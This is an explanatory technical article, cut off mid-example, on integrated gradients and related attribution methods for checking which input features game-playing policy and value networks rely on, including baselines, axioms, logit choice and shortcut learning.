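# Integrated gradients and other attribution methods for checking which input features a game-playing network relies on

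## Policy networks, value networks and what it means to rely on a feature

Attribution methods assign each part of a neural network's input a share of one of the network's outputs. For a network that plays chess, the parts are pieces on squares and the output might be the probability of a particular move. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods. The method compares the input with a reference input, called the baseline, and sums the network's gradients along a path between the two.

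Researchers who apply attribution to game-playing networks mostly want to know whether a network uses the features its designers intended or others that happened to correlate with winning. Games suit this question because anyone with the game and the network can check the answer. If an attribution method assigns most of the weight to a knight, a researcher can remove the knight from the board and see whether the network chooses a different move.

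### Two outputs, and a search on top

A policy network maps a game state to a probability for each available action. A value network maps a game state to an estimate of the future reward or the chance of winning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used separate policy and value networks. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined them into a single network $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, which takes a position $s$ and returns a vector of move probabilities $p$ and a value estimate $v$ (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

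Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the design to chess and to shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. Training minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $\pi$ is the distribution over moves that a search produced, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. So the value output learns to predict the result, and the policy output learns to imitate a search.

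In video games, the usual design with both outputs is the actor-critic agent. The actor is the policy, which picks the actions, and the critic is the value estimate, which training uses to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. A3C, one of the algorithms described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), learns the two jointly. After training, only the actor chooses actions, so deleting the critic's final layer would not change the agent's behavior. An attribution for the value output therefore doesn't directly explain the agent's actions, though it is still a clue because the two outputs often share most of their layers. A third design, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), has no separate policy. It estimates the return for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

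Many board-game programs choose moves with a Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply playing the network's most probable move. The search repeatedly follows a path down a tree of possible continuations, at each step giving priority to moves with a high policy probability, a good average value and few visits so far. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program queries the network once and updates the averages on the way back up. AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times per move during training. When the search ends, the program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it.

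Programs play much better with search than with the network alone. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero's bare network an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a network from the Go program KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search, and that with 512 simulated continuations per move it is over 600 points above the best human.

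Chess networks are also strong without search, although their strength is hard to measure. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite a bot that uses only the policy output of Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, and has reached blitz and rapid ratings over 2600 on the website Lichess. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, report that another chess network that plays without tree search has a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, while the same network has a rating of 2299 in a tournament of engines.

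An attribution for the network explains the move the network proposes, but the search may well choose a different one. Miłosz and colleagues found that when the released Leela network they studied fails a puzzle, it ranks the winning move second 71% of the time. A search that examined a few candidates would probably find many of those moves. A heatmap for the network's first choice would then explain a move that the full program never plays.

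### Pixels, planes and statistics

What can count as a feature depends on what goes into the network, and three kinds of input recur.

Agents that play video games often take the screen image as input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, none of which represents a coin or an enemy on its own. The attribution method does not group pixels into objects, so someone has to choose how to group them before any claim about "the coin" makes sense.

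Programs for board games usually take as input a stack of planes, each the size of the board. A plane for white rooks has a 1 on every square with a white rook and a 0 everywhere else. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues encode a chess position in 119 planes. Twelve planes show the pieces (six types for each side) and two record repetitions. The network gets these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, 112 in total. The other seven planes hold the player's colour, castling rights and two move counters. The counters are ordinary numbers, and everything else is 0 or 1.

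This encoding complicates attribution in two ways. A value of 0.5 on the rook plane describes half a rook, which no game can produce, but a method that moves gradually from an empty board to the real one passes through such values. Also, an experimenter who deletes a knight only from the current position leaves it in the seven older positions stored in the history planes.

The remaining kind of input is a vector of game statistics, such as health, gold or the number of units. Older chess programs worked this way. NeuroChess, from 1995, had 175 handcrafted input features, and *Chess AI* (2021) mentions the number of weak pawns and the relative position of knight and queen as examples. Attributions are easiest to read here because every number already has a name. But the numbers come in different units and tend to rise and fall together (a player who is ahead has more of nearly everything),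 so it can be hard to tell which ones the network depends on.

### Intended features and shortcuts

An intended feature is one that the designers want the network to use. A shortcut is an unintended feature that predicts success in training but may stop doing so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the objects appeared in other places.

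At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar pictures can't separate these rules, because they give the same answers on all of them. Nothing in the pictures marks shape as the right rule, even though people expect it to be.

The same problem arises in games, where Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give it a precise form. Their example is a mouse in a maze, with cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The designers want the mouse to go to the cheese; "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that mostly leads to the same behaviour. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}$ for the return under the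 proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, every best route to the corner is a best route to the cheese. If all the training levels are like that, a perfect score is what a cheese-seeking mouse would get and also what a corner-seeking mouse would get.

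Including a few distinguishing levels in training may not determine whether the mouse learns to seek the cheese or the corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, this policy scores within 0.001 of the best possible policy. Training that stops within that distance of the optimum can therefore produce a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that ignores it and heads for the corner.

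This result shows what can happen, but finding out which rule a network actually learns takes experiments. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) provides part of the answer. In its experiments on synthetic image data, networks relied too heavily on features that were more "available", even when another feature predicted the label better. The paper uses "shortcut" only for a feature that is more available and less predictive than the intended one. That definition seems too narrow for games, since a corner that always holds the cheese predicts reward just as well as the cheese does. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition.

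The sure way to tell the two mice apart is to move the cheese. Attribution is attractive because it seems to tell them apart using only ordinary mazes, by checking whether a heatmap highlights the cheese. Whether that check works depends on what the heatmap measures.

### Three meanings of "relies on"

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general form of an attribution method. Given an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and one chosen output $S_c(x)$, such as the score for a single action, the method returns one number for each input feature, $R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N$. The numbers form a heatmap, or saliency map, when they are arranged in the shape of the screen or board and drawn as colours, often red for features that raise the output and blue for those that lower it.

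The label "saliency map" covers different quantities. In the original saliency maps, each number was the absolute value of a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead uses "saliency" for the effect a feature actually had on the output, and "sensitivity" for the gradient. Asking which of three things a given map is supposed to show is safer than relying on the label.

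Sensitivity means that a small change to the feature changes the output. Contribution means that the feature accounts for part of the output, compared with some baseline. Causal dependence means that removing or altering the feature in the game changes play. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, and show that the two agree in general only for linear models. Causal dependence differs from both because it concerns what the agent does.

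An invented example shows all three coming apart. An agent has two actions, attack and retreat, and takes whichever has the higher score. The score for retreat is always 3. The score for attack is

$$2\min(a, 3) + 4w + 0.5g$$

where $a$ is the agent's armour, $w$ is 1 if the enemy's weak spot is exposed and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the agent's gold. Right now $a = 5$, $w = 0$ and $g = 4$, so attack scores 8 and the agent attacks. The baseline sets everything to zero.

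| Feature | Sensitivity (slope) | Contribution to the attack score | Change in the game | What the agent does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armour | 0 | 6 | Remove all armour | Retreats |
| Weak spot | 4 | 0 | Expose the weak spot | Still attacks |
| Gold | 0.5 | 2 | Remove all gold | Still attacks |

A sensitivity map would highlight the weak spot and show nothing for armour, although armour is the only one of the three features that decides the action. Armour beyond 3 adds nothing, so the score is flat with respect to armour at the current state. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use the same kind of flat spot to argue against plain gradients. The contribution column does better, but it assigns a quarter of the score to gold, which makes no difference to the decision.

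Even these answers depend on the choice of baseline and of which output to explain. With a baseline of 3 armour, the contribution of armour drops to zero, because taking away two points changes nothing, even though taking away all five makes the agent retreat. The table also explains only the attack score. If gold raised the retreat score by the same amount, it would still contribute 2 to the attack score but would not affect the choice between the actions. The same holds for a policy network that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, with the softmax function, since adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

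"Play changes" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the next action or to the result of the whole game. It also matters how the experimenter makes the change. If they edit the number that goes into the network, the agent still has its armour but gets a false reading. If they take the armour away in the game, the loss also affects everything that follows.

### The families of method

Gradient methods take the slope of the output with respect to each input feature at the actual state, and some variants average the slope over noisy copies of the input or multiply it by the input. Path methods, such as integrated gradients, add up slopes along a route from the baseline to the actual input. Relevance propagation passes the output's value back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, until the shares reach the input. Perturbation methods mask, blur or alter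 part of the input, run the network again and record the difference. Shapley methods, which borrow from cooperative game theory, average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed.

Plain gradients measure how sensitive the network's output is to each input feature, while path methods, relevance propagation and Shapley values split credit for the output among the features. Perturbation comes closest to a causal test, provided that the altered input is a state the game could reach, which a screen partly covered by a grey square usually is not.

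## How integrated gradients works

The simplest way to turn a gradient into an attribution is to multiply it by the input, a method called gradient times input. This is exact for a linear model, where each feature adds its slope times its value to the output. In a deep network, the slope changes with the input, so the slope at the actual input may reveal little about how much each feature contributed to the output.

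*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of integrated gradients on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes an extreme case. An image classifier gave a photograph the label "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961, but gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, came to only 0.000046. Dimming the photograph step by step towards black showed that, as brightness increases, the score levels off at about a fifth of full brightness. At full brightness the score was therefore saturated, meaning that a small change to any pixel hardly affected it.

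Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients mattered in a photograph of a reflex camera. Most of those pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out these areas, the score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network didn't need them. Both the score and the raw score before the softmax also flattened in all thirty photographs that they picked at random. They hypothesize that slopes flatten once a network has learned a feature well. If that is right, plain gradients are least useful for well-trained agents, which are the agents people most want to check.

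### From one slope to an average slope

An invented example makes the repair easy to follow. Take a detector for three pieces in a row, where $x_i$ is 1 if the player has a piece on square $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$F(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

The function outputs 1 for a full row and 0 for anything less. At $(1,1,1)$ the slope is 1 for each input, so gradient times input assigns an attribution of 1 to each piece. The attributions add up to 3, although the output is 1.

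A detector for any piece in the row, $G(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, also outputs 1 at the full row, but it is saturated there, so gradient times input gives each piece 0. The attributions add up to none of the output here, compared with three times the output in the previous case.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the end point with the average slope along the path to it. Here the path starts at the empty row, and all three inputs rise together from 0 to 1. When each input equals $\alpha$, the output of $F$ is $\max(0, 3\alpha - 2)$. The output stays at 0 until $\alpha = 2/3$, and after that the slope for each input is 1. The average slope over the path is therefore 1/3. Each piece's share is this average multiplied by the change in its input, which is 1, so each piece gets 1/3 and the three shares add up to the output.

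For a general input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value between those two points. The attributions for all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This property, called completeness, follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the line.

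The detector for any piece, $G$, gets the same attributions. Its slope is 1 until $\alpha = 1/3$ and 0 afterwards, so each piece again receives 1/3. But removing one piece switches $F$ off and leaves $G$ at 1. The attributions therefore don't show whether the network needs all three pieces or any one of them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan write in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

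### Computing it and checking the sum

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so a program evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With ten points, at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1.0$, the three-in-a-row detector has a nonzero slope only at the last four. The average slope is therefore 0.4 instead of 1/3, and the attributions add up to 1.2. The correct total is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 here, so the error of 0.2 can be detected without knowing the true attributions. Twenty points give 0.35 each and a total of 1.05, and a hundred give 0.34 each and a total of 1.02. Moving the ten points to the middle of each step (0.05, 0.15 and so on) gives 0.3 each, which halves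 the error from 0.2 to 0.1.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend making this check every time and adding points if the total is off. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. A value network whose estimate changes sharply with one tactical detail may be just as nonlinear, so a number of points that works for quiet positions may be too small for sharp ones.

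The check only tests the arithmetic. It can miss errors that cancel out, and a correct computation passes it with any baseline and along any path. Suppose the path fills the squares one at a time, in the order 1, 2, 3. The output of $F$ changes only while the third square is being filled, so the third piece gets an attribution of 1, the others get 0, and the total is still correct.

Completeness also requires a condition that the original proof stated too loosely. Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the function must be differentiable at almost every point of the path, and that being differentiable at almost every point of the input space is not enough. Their example is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The two inputs are equal along the whole path, and the function has no partial derivative with respect to either input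 where they are equal. Board games seem more exposed to this problem than photographs, because inputs that all go from 0 to 1 stay equal along a straight path. The software still returns numbers at a tie, but its convention for handling ties determines which square gets the credit.

The sample code on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog is correct only for a black baseline, because it scales the image down towards zero and multiplies the average gradient by the image. Anyone who wants another baseline has to change both steps.

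### The axioms

The three inventors of integrated gradients justified their method by writing down properties that any attribution method ought to have, because they decided that no experiment would settle the matter. An experiment could, for instance, delete the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the score drops. But a surprising result can come from the network, the attribution method or the unnatural images that the deletions create, and the inventors could not think of a test that separated the three.

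Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this test when the output is saturated. Second, a feature that the function ignores must get zero attribution. For example, the three-in-a-row detector ignores a piece in the far corner of the board, so that piece gets zero.

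Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal structure. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods of the relevance-propagation family, lack it because they replace gradients with differences over a finite step. The chain rule ensures that gradients computed layer by layer don't depend on the network's internal structure, but it doesn't generally hold for finite differences. If two training runs ended with different weights but the same function, these methods might therefore produce different heatmaps for the two networks.

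Completeness is the sum rule above. Linearity means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the two functions' attributions. If a program adds a row detector to a column detector, the attributions for each can be computed separately and added. An attribution method preserves symmetry if two interchangeable features get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The three squares of the row are interchangeable, but the path that fills them one at a time gives them unequal attributions.

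### Cost sharing and the uniqueness claim

The formula is older than deep learning. Economists use it to split the cost of a shared facility among its users, where $x_i$ is user $i$'s demand and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands together. The mathematics goes back to *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. Billera, Heath and Raanan turned it into a pricing rule, as *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts, and their 1978 paper applied it to internal telephone bills. Under this rule, the price per unit is the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and each user pays price times quantity. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same calculation, with a network's output in place of the cost and its inputs in place of the demands.

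In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved directly that every additive cost-sharing method is a sum of path methods. In these methods, the path runs from zero to the actual demands, and the Aumann–Shapley rule uses the straight path.

Two claims by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan are not true as stated. The first, which relies on this theorem, is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule that ignored features get zero attribution. The second, which is their own, is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

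*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies the flaw in the claim about path methods. Friedman's theorem concerns costs that never fall when demand rises, and shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall when a piece appears on the board, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that the economic setting rules out. One such method follows a path that doubles back on itself. It satisfies all four properties but can assign a negative share to a feature that only ever raises the output. The paper repairs the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. The remaining methods are path methods whose paths never double back, and weighted averages of such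 methods.

The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the symmetry rule restricts the path only when two interchangeable features have the same baseline value and the same input value. In all other cases the path can curve, and they constructed a curved path that satisfies the rule. This counterexample refutes the theorem, though they call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

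*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives correct versions of the uniqueness result. One adds the requirement that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must leave the attributions unchanged. Among path methods whose paths never double back, only integrated gradients satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. The paper also uses other lists of axioms to prove that integrated gradients is unique among attribution methods in general. One list includes proportionality, which requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

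Someone who accepts one of these lists, and has already chosen an output and a baseline, is committed to integrated gradients. Allowing averages over several paths admits other methods, including the Shapley value, which averages over one path for each order of revealing the features. The two methods can disagree sharply. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also think it unlikely that one method is best for every purpose.

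In another of their examples, $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to $x_1$. They consider this fair because $x_1$ enters the product a hundred times. The result is awkward for board games, where $x_1$ might record whether a piece is on a square. Then $x_1$ is always 0 or 1, so $x_1^{100}$ equals $x_1$, and the function has the same value as $x_1 x_2$ in every real position. Yet for $x_1 x_2$, integrated gradients gives each input half. The difference comes entirely from fractional values of $x_1$, which never occur in a real position.

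### Which output to explain

A game-playing network has several outputs, and the choice of output determines what an attribution explains. Attributing the value output explains why the network rates a position as it does. To explain a move, one can attribute its logit (the raw score before the softmax), its probability, or the difference between its logit and another move's.

The choice can greatly change the attributions. Suppose a policy network chooses between two moves, A and B, with logits $F + 2x_4$ and $2x_4$ respectively, where $F$ is the three-in-a-row detector and $x_4$ marks a piece elsewhere on the board. With all four pieces present and a baseline of zero, the attributions are as follows.

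| Output explained | Each piece in the row | Fourth piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of A | 0.077 | 0 | 0.231 |

A heatmap for the logit of A would show the fourth piece as by far the most important, although it doesn't affect the choice. With no pieces on the board, the two moves are equally likely, so the probability of A rises only from 0.5 to 0.731.

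Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make the general case for probabilities. Write $z_i$ for the logits and $y_i$ for the probabilities. Then the slope of the probability of option $c$ with respect to an input $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i y_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

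The bracket compares option $c$ with the average over all options, weighted by their probabilities, so anything that raises every logit equally cancels out. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical probabilities but very different heatmaps for the logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered by adding the same term to all its logits. The change badly distorted the heatmaps for the logits but left the probabilities and their heatmaps unchanged.

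*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, reports that methods of the integrated-gradients type did better when they explained logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which studies a different family of heatmaps and favours probabilities, describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still under debate. All of this work concerns image classifiers. Even if logits work well on the networks in a benchmark, the logits of another network may still contain a shared term.

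For moves, the difference between two logits seems the best default output to attribute. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two moves' probabilities, because the softmax's shared normalizing term cancels, and it doesn't flatten out when one probability gets close to 1. It also matches the way players usually ask about moves, which is why one is better than another. By linearity, the heatmap for the difference is one move's heatmap minus the other's, provided both use the same baseline. However, the result depends on which move is used for comparison. A knight may explain why the network ranks a move above its second choice but have nothing to do with why it ranks the same move above its third.

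### Which baseline to use

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has a score near zero and also conveys a complete absence of signal. A near-zero score is not enough on its own, because a picture of a microscope could be altered until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the alterations. The near-zero target also has to be adapted for game-playing networks. Zero means an even game if a value network predicts results from −1 to 1, but the neutral value is 0.5 if it predicts the chance of winning. A move's probability in an empty position need not be near zero when only a few moves are available.

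The choice of baseline also decides which question the attributions answer, as the three-in-a-row detector shows at $(1,1,1)$.

| Baseline | Output there | Attributions | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty row, $(0,0,0)$ | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Why is the output higher than with no pieces? |
| Third piece missing, $(1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | What does the third piece add to the other two? |
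| Average row, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Why is the output higher than for a row of half-pieces? |
| Each of the eight possible rows in turn, results averaged | 1/8 on average | 7/24, 7/24, 7/24 | Why is the output higher than usual? |

A black screen is the standard baseline for images. A pixel that is black in the actual frame then has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its attribution is always zero, however much the agent depends on that pixel. An enemy drawn in black, or a black gap in the floor, would be missing from the heatmap. Lundstrom and colleagues list remedies from work on images, such as averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, or using many training images as baselines. The second is easy with games, since the agent's own play supplies plenty of real screens.

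An empty board is a legal position in Connect Four, where every game starts with one, but not in chess, where both kings are always on the board. A chess network still returns a value for an empty board, but nothing in training made that value meaningful. If the empty board is the baseline, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's value for the position being explained and its value for the empty board.

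The last two rows of the table show two methods that could each be called using an average baseline. One averages the positions first, which gives a baseline with half-pieces. The other averages the attributions over many real positions, which avoids fractional baselines, although the paths from those baselines still pass through fractional positions. Lundstrom and colleagues state the completeness rule for this second method: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, here $1 - 1/8 = 7/8$.

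If the baseline is the actual position with one piece removed, only one feature changes and the integral is unnecessary. By completeness, that piece's attribution is the output with the piece minus the output without it, which takes two runs of the network to calculate. Doing this for each piece of the row in turn gives 1, 1 and 1. These values don't add up to the output, and don't need to, because each measures the effect of a separate removal and the row needs every piece. This baseline suits measuring the effect of removing a particular piece, but not dividing credit for the whole position among the pieces.

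### Planes that overlap

Some encodings of a board store the same fact more than once. Suppose one plane marks the player's pieces, with entries $o_i$, and another marks the empty squares, with entries $e_i$. If the row holds no enemy pieces, each square is either the player's or empty, so $o_i + e_i = 1$. A network could then detect a full row in either of two ways:

$$\max(0,\; o_1 + o_2 + o_3 - 2) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max(0,\; 1 - e_1 - e_2 - e_3)$$

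The two formulas agree on every such row. A baseline with all planes set to zero describes squares that are neither occupied nor free. The formula that uses the empty squares outputs 1 on this baseline, because no square is marked as empty. It also outputs 1 for the full row, so there is no difference to explain and every attribution is zero. The heatmap would be blank even for a network that detects the row perfectly. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two formulas differ on unrealistic inputs and so count as different functions.

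The proper baseline for an empty board has zeros in the piece plane and ones in the empty-square plane. The formula that uses pieces then assigns 1/3 to each entry of the piece plane, and the formula that uses empty squares assigns 1/3 to each entry of the empty-square plane. Summing over the planes gives each square 1/3 with either formula. The sum has to keep the signs of the attributions. The heatmaps on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog sum absolute values over the three colour channels, which is fine for setting a pixel's brightness but breaks completeness and hides cases where two planes have attributions of opposite sign.

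The AlphaZero encoding of chess has no plane for empty squares, so zeros in all the piece planes describe an empty board. But setting the colour plane to zero can change which side the network is playing. It is safer to keep the colour, castling rights and move counters at their actual values in the baseline, which then gives them zero credit by construction.

Because some planes store earlier positions, the experimenter can sum credit by square or by piece. Both sums are legitimate, but they produce different heatmaps. A knight that moved two turns ago appears on its old square in the older planes, so a sum by square leaves part of its credit there. To credit the knight itself, the experimenter has to follow it from plane to plane.

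### Attribution to a hidden layer

The formula doesn't require the features to be inputs. Split the network at some layer, so that $F(x) = G(H(x))$, where $H$ computes the activations of that layer and $G$ computes the output from them. Write $h = H(x)$ for the actual activations and $h'$ for a baseline in the same layer. The attribution of hidden unit $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j - h'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G\big(h' + \alpha(h - h')\big)}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

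and the attributions add up to $G(h) - G(h')$. Researchers have applied this form to an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. Its appeal is that a hidden unit may respond to a whole object.

A related method, conductance, keeps the straight line in the input space and tracks the hidden units along it. Each unit's share is the integral along this line of the slope of $G$ with respect to that unit times the rate at which the unit changes. This avoids choosing a separate hidden baseline. But a hidden unit can switch on halfway along the line and then off again, so the path through the hidden units can double back. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths with an extra axiom, but note that they are evidently useful here.

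To test whether conductance finds units that matter, they also switched off units in a 152-layer image classifier in order of average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, switching off the highest-ranked units first quickly ruined the classifier's accuracy, while starting with the lowest-ranked did less harm than switching off units at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, which they put down to importance being spread evenly over the units.

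*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends integrated gradients for measuring how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. It cites *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, as an example of using the method on internal features. One advantage is speed, because integrated gradients needs a number of backward passes proportional to $d$ to measure every connection between two layers of $d$ features, whereas deleting the connections one at a time takes about $d^2$ runs of the network. The post's argument that the straight path is the only acceptable one needs at least one more axiom, because it relies on Friedman's theorem without the correction by Lundstrom and colleagues.

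The baseline is harder to choose for a hidden layer than for a board, because a hidden layer has no equivalent of a black screen. Apollo Research admits to having no principled way to pick one. A layer whose inputs are all zero may well produce nonzero outputs, and a layer given the average of its inputs usually doesn't produce the average of its outputs. With either zero or the average activation as the baseline, the attributions may therefore fail to add up from one layer to the next. Averaging over many inputs also breaks completeness, because Apollo Research takes the root mean square of the attributions to keep positive and negative ones from canceling, and the results no longer sum to any output.

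## Limits of attribution that hold for any network

Every complete attribution method needs a baseline. Take a network that outputs 1 for every input. No feature affects the output, so each should get zero, but with no baseline output to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) points out that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. It also proves that if a method is complete and gives ignored features zero, then for a function $f$ of a single feature, that feature must get $f(x_j) - f(x'_j)$, the output at its actual value minus the output at its baseline value. Changing the integration path therefore can't remove the dependence on the baseline.

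Dependence on the baseline does the most harm when a feature equals its baseline value, because the feature then gets zero attribution. This happens to black pixels when the baseline is a black screen. If the baseline is the starting position in chess, a rook that hasn't moved gets zero attribution, even if the network's whole assessment of the position depends on it.

One remedy is to use several baselines, so that a feature missed with one can be detected with another. But the resulting heatmaps may differ, and the method provides no way to choose between them. Another remedy is to use many real states as baselines and average the attributions. The rook then gets credit from every baseline position in which its square is empty. But averaging can also miss a feature. The attributions add up to the current output minus the average output, so they must sum to zero in any state that the network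 rates as average. If the output depends on only one feature, that feature then gets zero attribution.

It seems better to treat the baseline as part of the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report them together with the heatmap. The drawback is that attribution becomes more like an ordinary experiment as the question becomes more exact. For example, if the question is whether the network needs the rook, the baseline is the same position without it, so the attribution is just the result of removing the rook.

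### Inputs that never occur in play

Integrated gradients computes nearly all its gradients at inputs the network never saw in training, because the straight line from an empty board to a real position passes through fractions of pieces. When both ends of the line are real positions, completeness still guarantees that the attributions sum to the difference between the network's outputs at those positions, but it doesn't tie each piece's share of that total to the network's outputs on real positions.

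As the comparison of $x_1^{100} x_2$ with $x_1 x_2$ showed, two functions can agree on every real position and still divide the credit differently. An added term can shift the credit by any amount. Start with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ mark pieces on two squares and each piece gets 1/2 with an empty baseline, and add a term:

$$\tilde f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\, x_1 x_2 (x_1 - x_2)$$

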